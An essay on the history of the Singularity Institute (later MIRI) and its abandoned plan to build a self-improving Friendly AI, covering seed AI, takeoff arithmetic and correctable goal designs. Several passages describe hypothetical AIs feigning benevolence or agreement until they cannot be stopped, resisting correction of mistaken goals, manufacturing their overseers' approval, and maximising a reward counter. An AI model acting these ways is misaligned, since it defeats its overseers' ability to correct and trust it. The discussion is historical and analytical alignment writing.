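# Why the Singularity Institute abandoned its plan to build Friendly AI itself

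## The institute and the idea of a self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. The small non-profit aimed to write a computer program that would improve itself until it was more intelligent than any human being, and to make sure that the outcome was good for people. It never wrote the program, and now, under another name, it argues for an international ban on building such systems.

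Yudkowsky was twenty at the time and had been writing about superhuman AI since 1996. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropy chat mailing list, which was popular with transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits). These details come from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, which is a weak source. It dates the founding to 22 July, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives 27 July.

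Later histories usually credit the Atkinses with the start-up money. The institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status, and its donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists who feared a rogue AI more than nuclear or biological weapons. "Singularity" was the futurists' word for the point when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and ordinary forecasting fails. The institute was known as SIAI, later SI, and on 30 January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

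### A program that works on itself

The founders hoped to avoid writing an entire human-level mind by hand. They would instead write a program of modest ability that was good enough at programming to improve its own design. The improved program would then do the same, and so on until it passed human intelligence. Yudkowsky called such a program a seed AI.

A simple example shows why people might expect self-improvement to work. Suppose a program tests a thousand changes to its own code each day, and on average one change in a thousand makes it run 10 per cent faster. The first improvement takes a day. The program can then run 1,100 tests a day, so the second takes ten-elevenths of a day. The fiftieth takes less than a quarter of an hour, and all fifty together take just under eleven days. An ordinary optimising compiler, which translates code into a faster-running form, can also process its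 own code and come out faster. But the faster copy applies the same optimisations as before, so another pass gains nothing. The process speeds up only if each improvement helps the program find the next one.

Even then it can stall. Suppose the easy changes go first, and each improvement takes 20 per cent more tests to find than the one before. A 10 per cent gain in speed no longer covers the extra searching. Each step now takes about 9 per cent longer than the last, and the fiftieth improvement takes ten weeks. If the search grows only 5 per cent harder each time, the process still accelerates. So a great deal depends on the ratio between two numbers, and for real AI research nobody knew either of them. (Speed is also the crudest kind of gain. A seed AI was supposed to find better methods as well, which is harder to put a figure on.)

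In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what he named the intelligence explosion, in which machines clever enough to make themselves cleverer would find still more ways of doing so and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that diminishing returns would work against this and that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. They still expected it to be high, partly because if computers kept getting cheaper before the right software was developed, there would be enough machines to run many copies of it at high speed once it arrived. They also argued that evolution never optimised human beings for intelligence. Humans are the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent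 that could have done so, which leaves no reason to expect progress to stop near their level.

A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff, is an intelligence explosion that takes days to months. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* says the trigger is a machine that surpasses humans at designing AI, even if it doesn't match them at everything else, because such a machine could improve its own intelligence better than its makers could. Researchers and governments normally learn to make a technology safe by watching early versions go wrong, but in a fast takeoff the early versions would not last long enough to learn from.

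### Friendly AI

A program could go through all this and end up with almost any goal. The institute worried that an AI would be indifferent to people, not that robots would rebel, which its writers regarded as science fiction. People need energy and materials to stay alive, and an AI with some large goal of its own would have other uses for both. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom add in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that such an AI would correctly see that people do not want their resources taken, and would therefore treat them as a threat. They also point out that people will create the AI, and so may be able to influence what it wants.

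Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as getting actions that benefit people and do not harm them from any AI able to make real-world plans, including AIs far beyond that point. Because the definition covers these more advanced AIs, it rules out safety measures that rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false. Those might hold for a while but would fail as the program improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such an AI in check by force. That left building an AI that wanted the right things and would go on wanting them. By 2010 the institute's short definition was an AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement".

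Yudkowsky and colleagues used a story about Gandhi to explain why an AI's motivations should survive when it rewrites itself. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people killed. Similarly, an AI that can foresee the effects of a change to its own code should reject any change that would turn it against its present goals. The task was therefore to choose, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that already preferred to be Friendly, rather than to add a conscience module to restrain the AI. By the same reasoning, an AI that started with slightly wrong goals would defend those just as firmly.

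An AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be catastrophic. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of getting through all million with those goals intact would be only about 37 per cent. Testing could not rule out the danger, since an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was too powerful to stop. The institute therefore talked a great deal about guarantees. It wanted assurance about what an AI was trying to do, lasting through every rewrite, but did not hope to prove that the AI's actions would turn out well. Its model was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody could have proved from the code that Deep Blue would win, but inspection might have shown that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones.

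Another problem was which goals to give the AI. Human values change over time, and they are complicated in ways that people cannot see by introspection. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI fixed on the explicit morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might have to learn values by studying people instead of working from a written list. Most of this work is now called alignment. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he describes his work since 2001 as what people would now call aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work).

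### The argument for building it oneself

One could accept everything so far and conclude only that somebody ought to study the problem. The institute wanted to go further, and its reasons are scattered over a decade of web pages, talks and papers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, met a similar gap when he examined the institute's warning about other people's AI, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The warning was that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably have a hard takeoff and turn out badly for people. Anyone who wanted a clear argument for that, he wrote, had to construct it for themselves. (He did so, and rejected the premises.) Put together from the institute's own statements, the case for building a Friendly AI oneself runs like this:

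1. Greater-than-human AI is possible, and may come within decades.
2. It needs new ideas more than it needs hardware.
3. Whoever succeeds first decides the outcome for everyone.
4. The others who are likely to try will not take enough care.
5. So a careful group must be first.

The institute was less certain of the opening premise than its reputation suggests. Atkins and Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could be built within a few decades, given enough effort and money. The 2010 paper was more cautious, saying that human-level AI in the next few decades could be neither confidently predicted nor ruled out. The stakes were so large that the possibility was reason enough to plan for it.

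The plan to build AI with a small team depended on the claim that AI mainly needed new ideas. If it had mainly required buying computers or employing thousands of engineers, a charity funded by donations from a mailing list would have had no reason to try. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and a handful of people can have an insight. The same belief supports a fast takeoff, because surplus hardware accumulates for AI to use only if a missing idea is what delays it. Both arguments relied heavily on this suspicion, yet their own list of advantages that earlier AI researchers had lacked also included "enormous datasets" and hardware able to run computation-hungry algorithms, both of which money can buy.

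If takeoff is so fast that one program goes from modest to superhuman intelligence in weeks, no second project has time to catch up or correct it, so the first success decides everything. The 2010 paper likened human intelligence to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but important because it came first. The paper suggested that the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on the future for similar reasons.

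The argument for a careful team assumes that others will be careless, and the institute became more convinced of this over the years. Yudkowsky never had much faith in government. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him predicting in 2001 that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". But in the same passages he called regulation unnecessary because the make-up of the most advanced projects already tended to ensure Friendliness, which implied that a rival's lead would not be a disaster. By 2010 the institute was warning of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win, and it thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because the benefits of AI were so tempting. In 2013 Yudkowsky told the staff of a grant-making foundation that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of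 AI on its own, that he did not expect this to change, and that the mission was therefore to "just go do it" (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

The conclusion also assumes that a careful group can finish first, which the institute seldom spelled out. Such a group has to solve the problem of Friendliness in addition to everything its careless rivals have to solve. It can still finish first if it is much cleverer, if it starts much earlier, or if Friendliness adds little to the work. Otherwise the argument shows that a careful winner would be very good but gives no reason to expect one. Premise 2 makes a careful winner even harder to expect, because if a few people with the right insight are enough, a small careless group could also succeed.

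In a talk that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said openly that the institute itself was meant to be the careful group that built a Friendly AI. He explained that his job as a research fellow was to work out how to build one and then build it. The institute existed because a Friendly AI would not appear unless somebody made it: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." This wording comes from a commenter's own transcription, reposted in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). The commenter did not know when the talk took place, so it could be some years older than its upload. The quotation does fit what Yudkowsky wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), where he complained that the AI field had no respectable place for someone who intended to build an AGI and admitted that he was not yet ready to write the code.

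The institute's formal writing was milder. The 2010 paper describes its main approach as to "promote the development" of Friendly AI, not to develop it. Friendly AI theory was one of four research programmes the institute hoped to seed, alongside brain emulation, models of AI risk and better institutions. "We are too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves," the paper says. A MIRI text quoted by Wei Dai has a similar hedge, explaining that Yudkowsky usually spoke of Friendly AI being created by MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent" of MIRI.

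Neither MIRI nor any functional equivalent ever assembled the team. No single announcement ended the plan, and people who knew the institute well disagree about what the plan was. Wei Dai, who had argued against it since 2004, remembers that around 2013 it was common knowledge that MIRI meant to build a world-altering AI. He had first written that the AI was meant "to take over the world", but changed the phrase when others objected. One objector, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, recalls that the strategy in that time was to make progress on alignment, build a research field around the problem, and help the people who would make the big decisions about AGI think more clearly. Both may be right about the years they saw. If so, the institute gave up its founding purpose at some point without telling everyone, or perhaps without quite deciding to.

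## 2000 to 2003: the first plan to write the AI

Yudkowsky (1999) set out the institute's first plan in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published in January 2000, six months before the institute was founded. It described how to get from the software of the day to an AI more intelligent than people, and proposed a Singularity Institute to organise the work. By his own account, he thought of the route in the early hours of 28 April 1999. The plan has more than 300 footnotes and is probably the institute's most detailed account of the steps, staff and money that building an AI would take.

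In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build AI before anyone developed nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules. The institute's later aim was to build it before careless AI developers did. He expected nanotechnology to lead to wars that could kill everyone, and he thought there was about an even chance of its arriving by 2010. He expected AI around 2020 at the current rate of progress, so he thought someone had to speed it up by ten years or more, and he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He thought there was so little time that people had to accept more or less any Singularity they could get. He wanted later versions of the AI to have a safe goal system, but he said little about how to make one. He was more worried that the institute's board would lose its nerve at the last minute and demand unworkable safety laws.

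### An industry first, then a mind

Yudkowsky did not think that one project could write a mind. A mind was too complex, he argued, for any single group with a realistic budget. He wanted to get most of the work out of other people, and the plan was a sequence of products that they would have their own reasons to use and improve:

1. Flare, a new programming language, would make it easier to write programs that work on other programs.
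2. Aicore, a free AI framework written in the open by volunteers, would help ordinary companies find bugs and write software more cheaply.
3. An industry would grow up around Aicore, as one had around the free operating system Linux, and copies of the AI would swap useful tricks over the internet.
4. The AI would learn to translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. It could do the same to its own code.
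5. A research project named Elisson would turn the best version of Aicore into a true seed AI, able to redesign itself creatively.
6. The institute would quietly rent a supercomputer and run it.

The model for Aicore was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and could revise them. It had done well at a war game and at designing computer chips, and Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind. He proposed to give Aicore a separate module for each subject. A module for cash flow, for example, would need data structures to represent payments and debts, and small routines to notice simple facts about them. It would also need links to the AI's goals, so that the AI could understand what a payment was for and eventually invent a better arrangement. Anyone could write a new module, and Aicore would supply the general machinery for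 planning and learning.

Yudkowsky saw that self-improvement might stall along the way. He wondered whether the AIs sharing tricks over the internet would find all the easy ones in the first two days and nothing interesting after that. The compiler example stalls in the same way, and he did not think optimising code was enough to prevent this. The AI would also need some creativity, which the Elisson project was meant to provide. Once the project brought a program near human level, he expected the program to go past it without stopping. He argued that modern humans program better than Neanderthals would have, so a small gain in intelligence around that level should bring a large gain in programming ability.

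He then expected the AI to develop nanotechnology within days, using cheap laboratory equipment in the institute's basement. Tiny machines would reproduce in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Wei Dai recalled that the institute meant to build a world-altering AI. His recollection concerns a much later period, but the founder's plan in 2000 had the same aim.

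Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years, with one full-time programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore. Around $10 million would pay for proper development teams, offices and a publicist, and he thought the institute should definitely succeed with $100 million or more. He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses, and the institute had nowhere near the larger sums in these years. He hoped for a usable Flare within two years, an Aicore that did something impressive within three, and a substantial number of users after four, which would leave six years for everything else.

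The plan also needed people, and he estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful helper. He was very reluctant to run the institute himself and advertised for someone charismatic with a talent for organising. He hoped to find other geniuses for the research but did not count on it. He thought his existing ideas were enough to proceed with, though he expected to laugh at that belief in five years.

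### The change of September 2000

Two months after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky added a notice to the top of the plan declaring large parts of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer intended to work in the open. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, with the old plan as a fallback if this proved too hard.

He gave a better understanding of seed AI as the main reason. He had described the design of Elisson in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, published online in 1998. After rewriting it in 2000 as *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, he believed that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He lowered his estimate because he had thought further about the design. Nobody had built any part of a seed AI in the meantime, so there was no prototype to check the estimate against.

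So the institute came to favour a small private team because the problem had started to look easier. Concern about releasing dangerous ideas is not among the reasons in the notice. The change also removed most of the original plan's grounds for expecting success. The seed AI project would have no crowd of volunteers, no companies paying to improve the tools, and no stock of working modules to draw on. A few people would have to do all that work themselves or write a program that could do it for them.

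In the original plan, openness was also meant to keep the institute's leaders in check. Yudkowsky did not trust boards of directors, including the one he expected to sit on. If the institute's board interfered with the AI, the engineers were to leave with the public code and found another institute. He even wanted to publish staff salaries and give departing employees copies of the contact lists. A private team could not use public code as a check on its leaders, so more depended on its members' character and on whether the AI itself could correct their mistakes.

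### What a mind needs

Yudkowsky developed the design further in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper for an academic collection that Ben Goertzel was co-editing. He argued that AI had failed for decades because researchers kept looking for a single key to intelligence, such as logic or artificial neural networks. He called this "physics envy". Physicists find simple laws underneath complicated events, but evolution built the brain from many specialised parts, most of which are useless without the others.

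He illustrated the point with a hypothetical eye that needs five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in a fifth of the population. If the genes vary independently, only one person in 3,125 is born with a complete eye. The chances multiply in a similar way for a team building a mind. If the team has an 80% chance of getting each of five essential parts right, it has only about a 33% chance of getting all five right.

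The paper divides a mind into five levels, each made from the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To see what a programmer would have had to build at each level, suppose a seed AI is examining a slow program, perhaps part of itself, that repeatedly searches the same long list for the same name.

Code is the bottom level, equivalent to nerve cells in a brain, and the only level that programmers already knew how to write. Yudkowsky remarked that knowing an AI is made of code is little help in building one, just as someone who knows that a bicycle is made of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them. The team would have to write the routines and data structures for all the levels above code.

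A sensory modality is a sense together with the machinery that interprets its input. People see edges and surfaces without working them out, but they have no such sense for computer programs. In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had compared a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture dot by dot. A seed AI was to have a sense for code. The team would have to write many small detectors so that the AI noticed at once that two searches of a list were identical, or that nothing had changed the list between them. The same machinery would also have to run without input, so that the AI could picture a program that did not exist yet.

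Yudkowsky thought that leaving out the senses was one of the mistakes early AI researchers had made. He admitted that the failure of their programs did not prove this, since the programs also lacked other human abilities, such as walking on two legs. But he argued that the senses also serve the rest of the mind, because people use them to imagine things as well as to perceive them. An AI without senses would need something else to do that job.

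At the level of concepts, the AI would need the general idea of wasted repetition. It would have to form the idea from examples, recognise it in very different programs, and use it to imagine the slow program without the waste. Programmers could not supply every such idea by hand, so they would have to write code that formed concepts. A common shortcut was the semantic network, a diagram in which a label such as "repetition" is linked to another such as "slow". Yudkowsky called these networks poisonous to AI research. A program can store both labels and the link between them without being able to recognise repetition in anything.

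A thought combines concepts for a particular occasion, as in "keep the result of the first search and use it again." The AI may never need that exact combination a second time. The team would have to build a way of combining concepts so that each changed the picture the others had produced, and so that the AI detected when the result made no sense.

Deliberation is a train of thoughts with a purpose. An AI considering whether to store a result, for example, would predict how much time this would save, realise that another part of the program sometimes alters the list the result depends on, and work out how to tell when the result is out of date. It would then plan a test. Deliberation would require memory, goals and some control over its own attention. A seed AI would redesign itself at the level of deliberation.

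All this seems too much for a handful of people, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it was hard. His rule for AI was that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even for somebody who has allowed for the rule. But he thought a small team had a chance because it could do the work in a different order from evolution, which had to produce very elaborate animals before general intelligence appeared. Human designers could plan ahead and include a crude version of every part from the beginning. This would give them a complete but very stupid mind, and any intelligence it had would help to build the rest.

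The plan therefore depended on how crude the parts could be. If a feeble version of all five levels could already do useful work on its own design, a few programmers might reach that point. If the AI could help only once each level was nearly as good as a human's, the team would have to build almost the whole mind by hand, which Yudkowsky himself had said no single project had the resources to do. A prototype would have given some indication of which was true, but the institute did not have one.

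The 2002 paper is also in some tension with the institute's later suspicion that AI mainly needed a new insight, because Yudkowsky argued in it that no single insight would be enough.

### Goals that expect correction

The argument from the Gandhi story implies that a self-improving AI would protect even a goal that a programmer had mistyped, so the mistake could become permanent. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would want its makers to correct it.

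The AI was to treat the goals in its memory as a description of something outside itself. That description could be wrong, so the AI would have reason to welcome corrections. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. When programmers told the AI that something was good or bad, it would treat the statement as evidence about what Friendliness was and weigh it like other evidence.

Suppose a programmer gives a traffic-control AI the goal of minimising road accidents. The AI works out that closing every road would prevent all accidents, and announces that it will close them. The programmer is horrified, and explains that people still have to get to work.

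If the AI's goal is simply to minimise accidents, the programmer has given it a reason to resist the new goal. Once it accepts that goal, it will open the roads and there will be accidents. That outcome is worse by its current goal, so it should refuse, or pretend to agree until nobody can stop it.

An AI of the kind Yudkowsky described would start out unsure what the instruction was meant to achieve. Suppose it assigns an 80 per cent chance that only accidents matter and a 20 per cent chance that accidents and travel both matter. If travel matters too, it expects the programmer to object to closing the roads 95 times in 100. If only accidents matter, it expects an objection 5 times in 100, through some misunderstanding. When the programmer objects, the two explanations have weights of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the chance that travel matters rises to 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about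 83 per cent. If a second programmer objects for independent reasons, it rises to about 99 per cent. The AI leaves the roads open, and it has not given up anything it wanted. It should have asked before announcing anything, because even at the start there was a 20 per cent chance that closing the roads would be a terrible mistake.

Sometimes no programmer will object to a mistake because they all share it. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. Suppose the programmers all belong to the left-hand party and tell their AI to keep cars on the left. The AI can trace this instruction to a wish to save lives and a belief about accident rates. If the figures show that driving on the right is safer, it can keep the wish and discard the instruction. Yudkowsky wanted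 a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

The AI was to question its own origins in a similar way, under what Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics. It would model how people had come to build it and look for where that process had gone wrong. If a typing error had changed its goals, the AI would have no reason to preserve the change, because it didn't come from anything the programmers wanted.

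This was also how Friendliness was supposed to survive self-modification. Suppose the traffic AI considers switching to a faster version of itself that treats the current description of Friendliness as final. If that description contained a mistake, the faster version would act on it forever, because it could no longer learn from objections. The present AI cares about what the description is meant to describe, so it should expect worse results from the new version and reject it. It would keep its ability to accept correction for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI run itself with deliberate faults to see whether its goals recovered.

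The scheme addresses a real difficulty, but it depends on the AI being right from the start about what a correction is evidence of. If the traffic AI came to believe that the right action is whatever its programmers approve of, it could close the roads and pressure the programmers until they approved. Their corrections wouldn't help, because the AI would have learnt to manufacture them. Looking into causes might expose the error, if the AI already had a sound idea of which causes count as errors. At some point the programmers have to get something right without help. Yudkowsky himself soon rejected these designs.

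### Hibbard's objection

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations drawn from *Creating Friendly AI*. The institute expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who it thought would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard argued that the institute was worrying about the wrong people, because researchers would not make the decisions about Friendliness.

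He agreed that the breakthroughs would probably come from individuals, many of them well-meaning. But he thought rich organisations would then hire them, buy the work or read it in the journals, and a government might seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and the owners of those computers would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would design them to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power. Only a strong public movement could force them to do otherwise, through laws and an agency to inspect AI projects.

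Hibbard put the hardware at about $5 billion, whereas in the 1999 plan Yudkowsky had hoped to rent a powerful enough computer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If Yudkowsky was right, a charity could run the decisive program before any large organisation took an interest. At anything near Hibbard's figure, the charity would need a very rich partner, who would have views about the AI's goals.

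Hibbard also criticized the guidelines' wording. Under the guidelines, the AI was to learn "valid" and "good" goals, respect its programmers' intentions and correct whatever was "mistaken", but he could not find a rigorous standard for any of these terms. In the traffic example, the outcome depends almost entirely on whose objection counts as a correction, and a company that owned the AI could decide that to suit itself. *Creating Friendly AI* contained a fuller definition of Friendliness, in which the AI would separate what all human minds have in common from individual quirks and work out a shared altruism from the common part. But Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligent AI could do that, and until the AI reached that level it would have whatever values its programmers had given it.

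He also complained that the institute's model of intelligence relied too much on Bayesian reasoning, which is how evidence is weighed in the traffic example, and neglected the senses and learning from reward. This criticism is fair of *Creating Friendly AI* taken alone, but less fair of the 2002 paper, which devoted a whole level to the senses.

The institute had already published part of its answer to the political argument. Besides Yudkowsky's remark about Congress, the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* had minus signs beside regulation and giving up the technology, and a plus sign beside selective support for projects. When Hibbard's critique appeared, the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he produced one. A defender of the guidelines argued that they concerned minds able to derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other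 values. Goertzel suggested that they really disagreed about speed, which seems right, because there is time for elections, laws and inspectors if AI takes decades to go from useful to dominant, but if it takes weeks, the first team's design determines the outcome before a legislature can meet.

But even if takeoff is fast, the first team may not be a good one. The institute assumed that more intelligent AI researchers would also be more responsible, and offered little evidence for this.

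Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had a good deal to say about politics, mainly as a source of interference, so Hibbard was slightly unfair to say that the institute failed to recognise it. Yudkowsky proposed to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade them if they succeeded. The project would keep copies of its work overseas, be ready to move to Australia or if necessary China, and prepare for its programmers to work anonymously. He thought the deep questions about what an AI should do were engineering questions, and that handing them to a board, a government or even a vote of the whole planet would probably make the answers worse. He asked who should decide how to program the last AI and answered, "Well, me, of course." He then gave what he called an observer-independent answer, that whoever understood the AI best should decide. Hibbard saw contempt for democracy in the debate that followed, and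 said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s.

### Flare, and the code that existed

Flare came closer to being built than any other part of the original plan. The institute launched it as an open-source project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, as KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported.

Flare was meant to be "annotative", which means that a programmer could attach a note to anything in a program without disturbing the rest. Suppose one part of a program stores a record of a man called Bob, with two hands and two legs, and a programmer working on another part, which deals with society, wants to add that Bob's social status is 19. The Singularity Institute (2001) explained that in Python, an existing language, the programmer could add this to Bob's record, but other code might then treat it as one of Bob's original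 features. The programmer also couldn't attach a further note to the plain number 19, for example to record where it came from. In Flare, each part of the program would keep its notes in its own space, and notes could have notes.

Flare would store programs in the same form as data, a branching structure of labelled pieces written in a format called XML. An AI could therefore annotate its own code as easily as it annotated Bob. It might mark one loop as slow and another step as safe only if a list was in order, and refer to those marks when it came to make changes. This was the sort of material that a sense for code would need. (People would not have to type XML. They would write in something that looked like Python, and the computer would translate.)

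In the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), under the heading "Earth needs Flare", the designers expected Flare to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. They had not yet written any code, and the Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to see the first line in late August. The Flare Project's home page listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky as architect, and still described the design as "proposed". The institute seems never to have released a usable version.

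The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. The project's home page has no notice or explanation of the cancellation, but the case for the language had been getting weaker since September 2000. In the original plan, Flare was to come first because it was easier than AI and would attract programmers, users and credit for the institute. The institute needed these much less once it no longer meant to start an industry. The AI didn't depend on Flare either, since the institute already expected to write the prototype in Python and complained only that it would not enjoy doing so. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky told an impatient correspondent that Flare was not yet at the top of his to-do list.

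By 2003, Elisson, the five-level mind, the self-correcting goal system and Aicore had all been described in writing. The institute had dropped Aicore before starting work on it. The only working program of his own that Yudkowsky mentions in *The Plan to Singularity* is a Python script that formatted the web page. The institute had not begun coding the AI in 2001 and does not appear to have begun by 2003. In 2008 Yudkowsky was still explaining that he was not ready to begin.

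## 2002 to 2006: the founder finds the problem harder

By his own account, Yudkowsky realised in late 2002 that he was not ready to write an AI. He had come to believe that the one he proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, and that he had missed this for six years. Most of the evidence comes from essays he wrote in 2008 to show readers how a clever person can go wrong. In one, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he warns that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year. An index of the series, the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the last step in 2003. But he already held the new view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), so he did not make it up in hindsight.

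### Why he had trusted a superintelligence

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs his argument of 1997. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, every outcome was worth the same, so he could ignore that possibility when deciding how to act and assume that life had a meaning. People had argued for 2,500 years about what that meaning was, which suggested that the question was probably too hard for them. He reasoned that a superintelligence could answer it and would then do what was right. He concluded that the best thing anyone could do was to build one quickly.

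He thought this also answered the worry that a superintelligence might wipe people out, because either that would be right, or nothing was right and nobody had grounds to object.

He had left out the possibility that human lives matter to human beings but the AI has no reason to care about them. Some invented figures show how this could change the decision. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it, which is worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance that nothing matters, which is worth 0. Not building the AI is worth 0 in every case. Counting only the first two cases, building it has an expected value of 50, and the second case doesn't affect the total. If the omitted case has the remaining 10 per cent chance, and building the AI is worth minus 1,000 in that case, the expected value falls to minus 50 and nobody should build it.

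Yudkowsky overlooked this case because he took "right" to mean a reason that would compel any mind that understood it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies this as the flaw. A mind might fully understand what people mean by "right" without being moved by it.

He gave up the old belief gradually. By the age of twenty he accepted that designers had to think about Friendliness, but he still regarded it as a precaution. He thought that designers who did not know whether one design would be Friendly should choose another that they knew would be. He did not claim to know whether a superintelligence could use its powers to turn everything within reach into paperclips.

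### Intelligence without a purpose of its own

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on the levels of the mind contrasted evolution and human thought as sources of clever designs. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that the AI in the paper looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for people to build, because they would not understand it. He later thought this reply was like supposing a flying machine needs feathers.

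By Yudkowsky's account, he changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. It involved a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen. If such an effect guarantees that a vase will be on a certain shelf at noon, somebody must have put it there in the morning, and must have had some reason to enter the room. Earlier events have to lead to the outcome, although the effect involves no desire or planning. This gave Yudkowsky a third example alongside evolution and human thought, and he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

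On this view, an AI has a model that predicts the outcome of each action and a utility function that scores each outcome. It takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Improving the model makes the AI better at getting high scores but does not change what earns them. So an AI would not adopt the right morality just by becoming more intelligent. It could learn exactly what people value and use that knowledge only to predict how they would try to stop it.

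Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is presumably because an AI that is still looking for its purpose has no reason to stop collecting things that might be useful.

This shows that a superintelligence could have a fatal goal. To show that almost any unplanned goal would be fatal, he also had to argue that people could live with only a very small share of possible goals, and for this he relied on the complexity of human values. Suppose people care about 245 things and programmers give the AI only the first ten. The AI has no reason to protect the other 235 when they get in its way. If the ten include safety and freedom from pain but not liberty, it might imprison everyone in comfort. He thought even that outcome unlikely, because programmers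 who made such a mistake would probably get the first ten wrong too. They might train an AI to make people smile and find that it covered the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

Nobody picks an AI's goals at random, so we can't infer from the size of the target alone how often people who aim at it will miss. The argument also depends on their having no reliable way to aim. Yudkowsky believed this too, because the programmers would not know which goal the AI had learnt from the examples they showed it.

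### No running it to find out

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky concludes that only one rule could have saved him while he was so ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." This rule left no room for trial and error with a powerful AI. His earlier plan had accepted the risk of a basic mistake because nanotechnology might arrive first. He now thought that even a good reason for taking that risk did not make the AI any safer.

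The designers therefore had to understand the AI before it became powerful. In 2004 Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. One was to keep a precisely stated goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. Another was to choose something good for the AI to do. The hardest was to find any way to specify a goal that did not automatically kill everyone.

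A team could solve the problem of keeping an AI's goal fixed and still fail by giving it the wrong goal. For example, the programmers might tell the AI to raise the total on a reward counter, which they meant as a measure of how pleased people were. If they proved that the AI would keep this goal through a million rewrites of its own code, they would have guaranteed that it kept building bigger counters, whether or not people were pleased.

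This ruled out two obvious ways to build an AI. One was to put parts together until something worked, without necessarily knowing why. The other was directed evolution, in which programmers make random changes and keep the versions that do best, so that nothing holds the goal fixed. Yudkowsky thought such methods could well produce a self-improving AI, and that they needed less skill every year as computers became more powerful, but that more computing power did not help with Friendliness at all.

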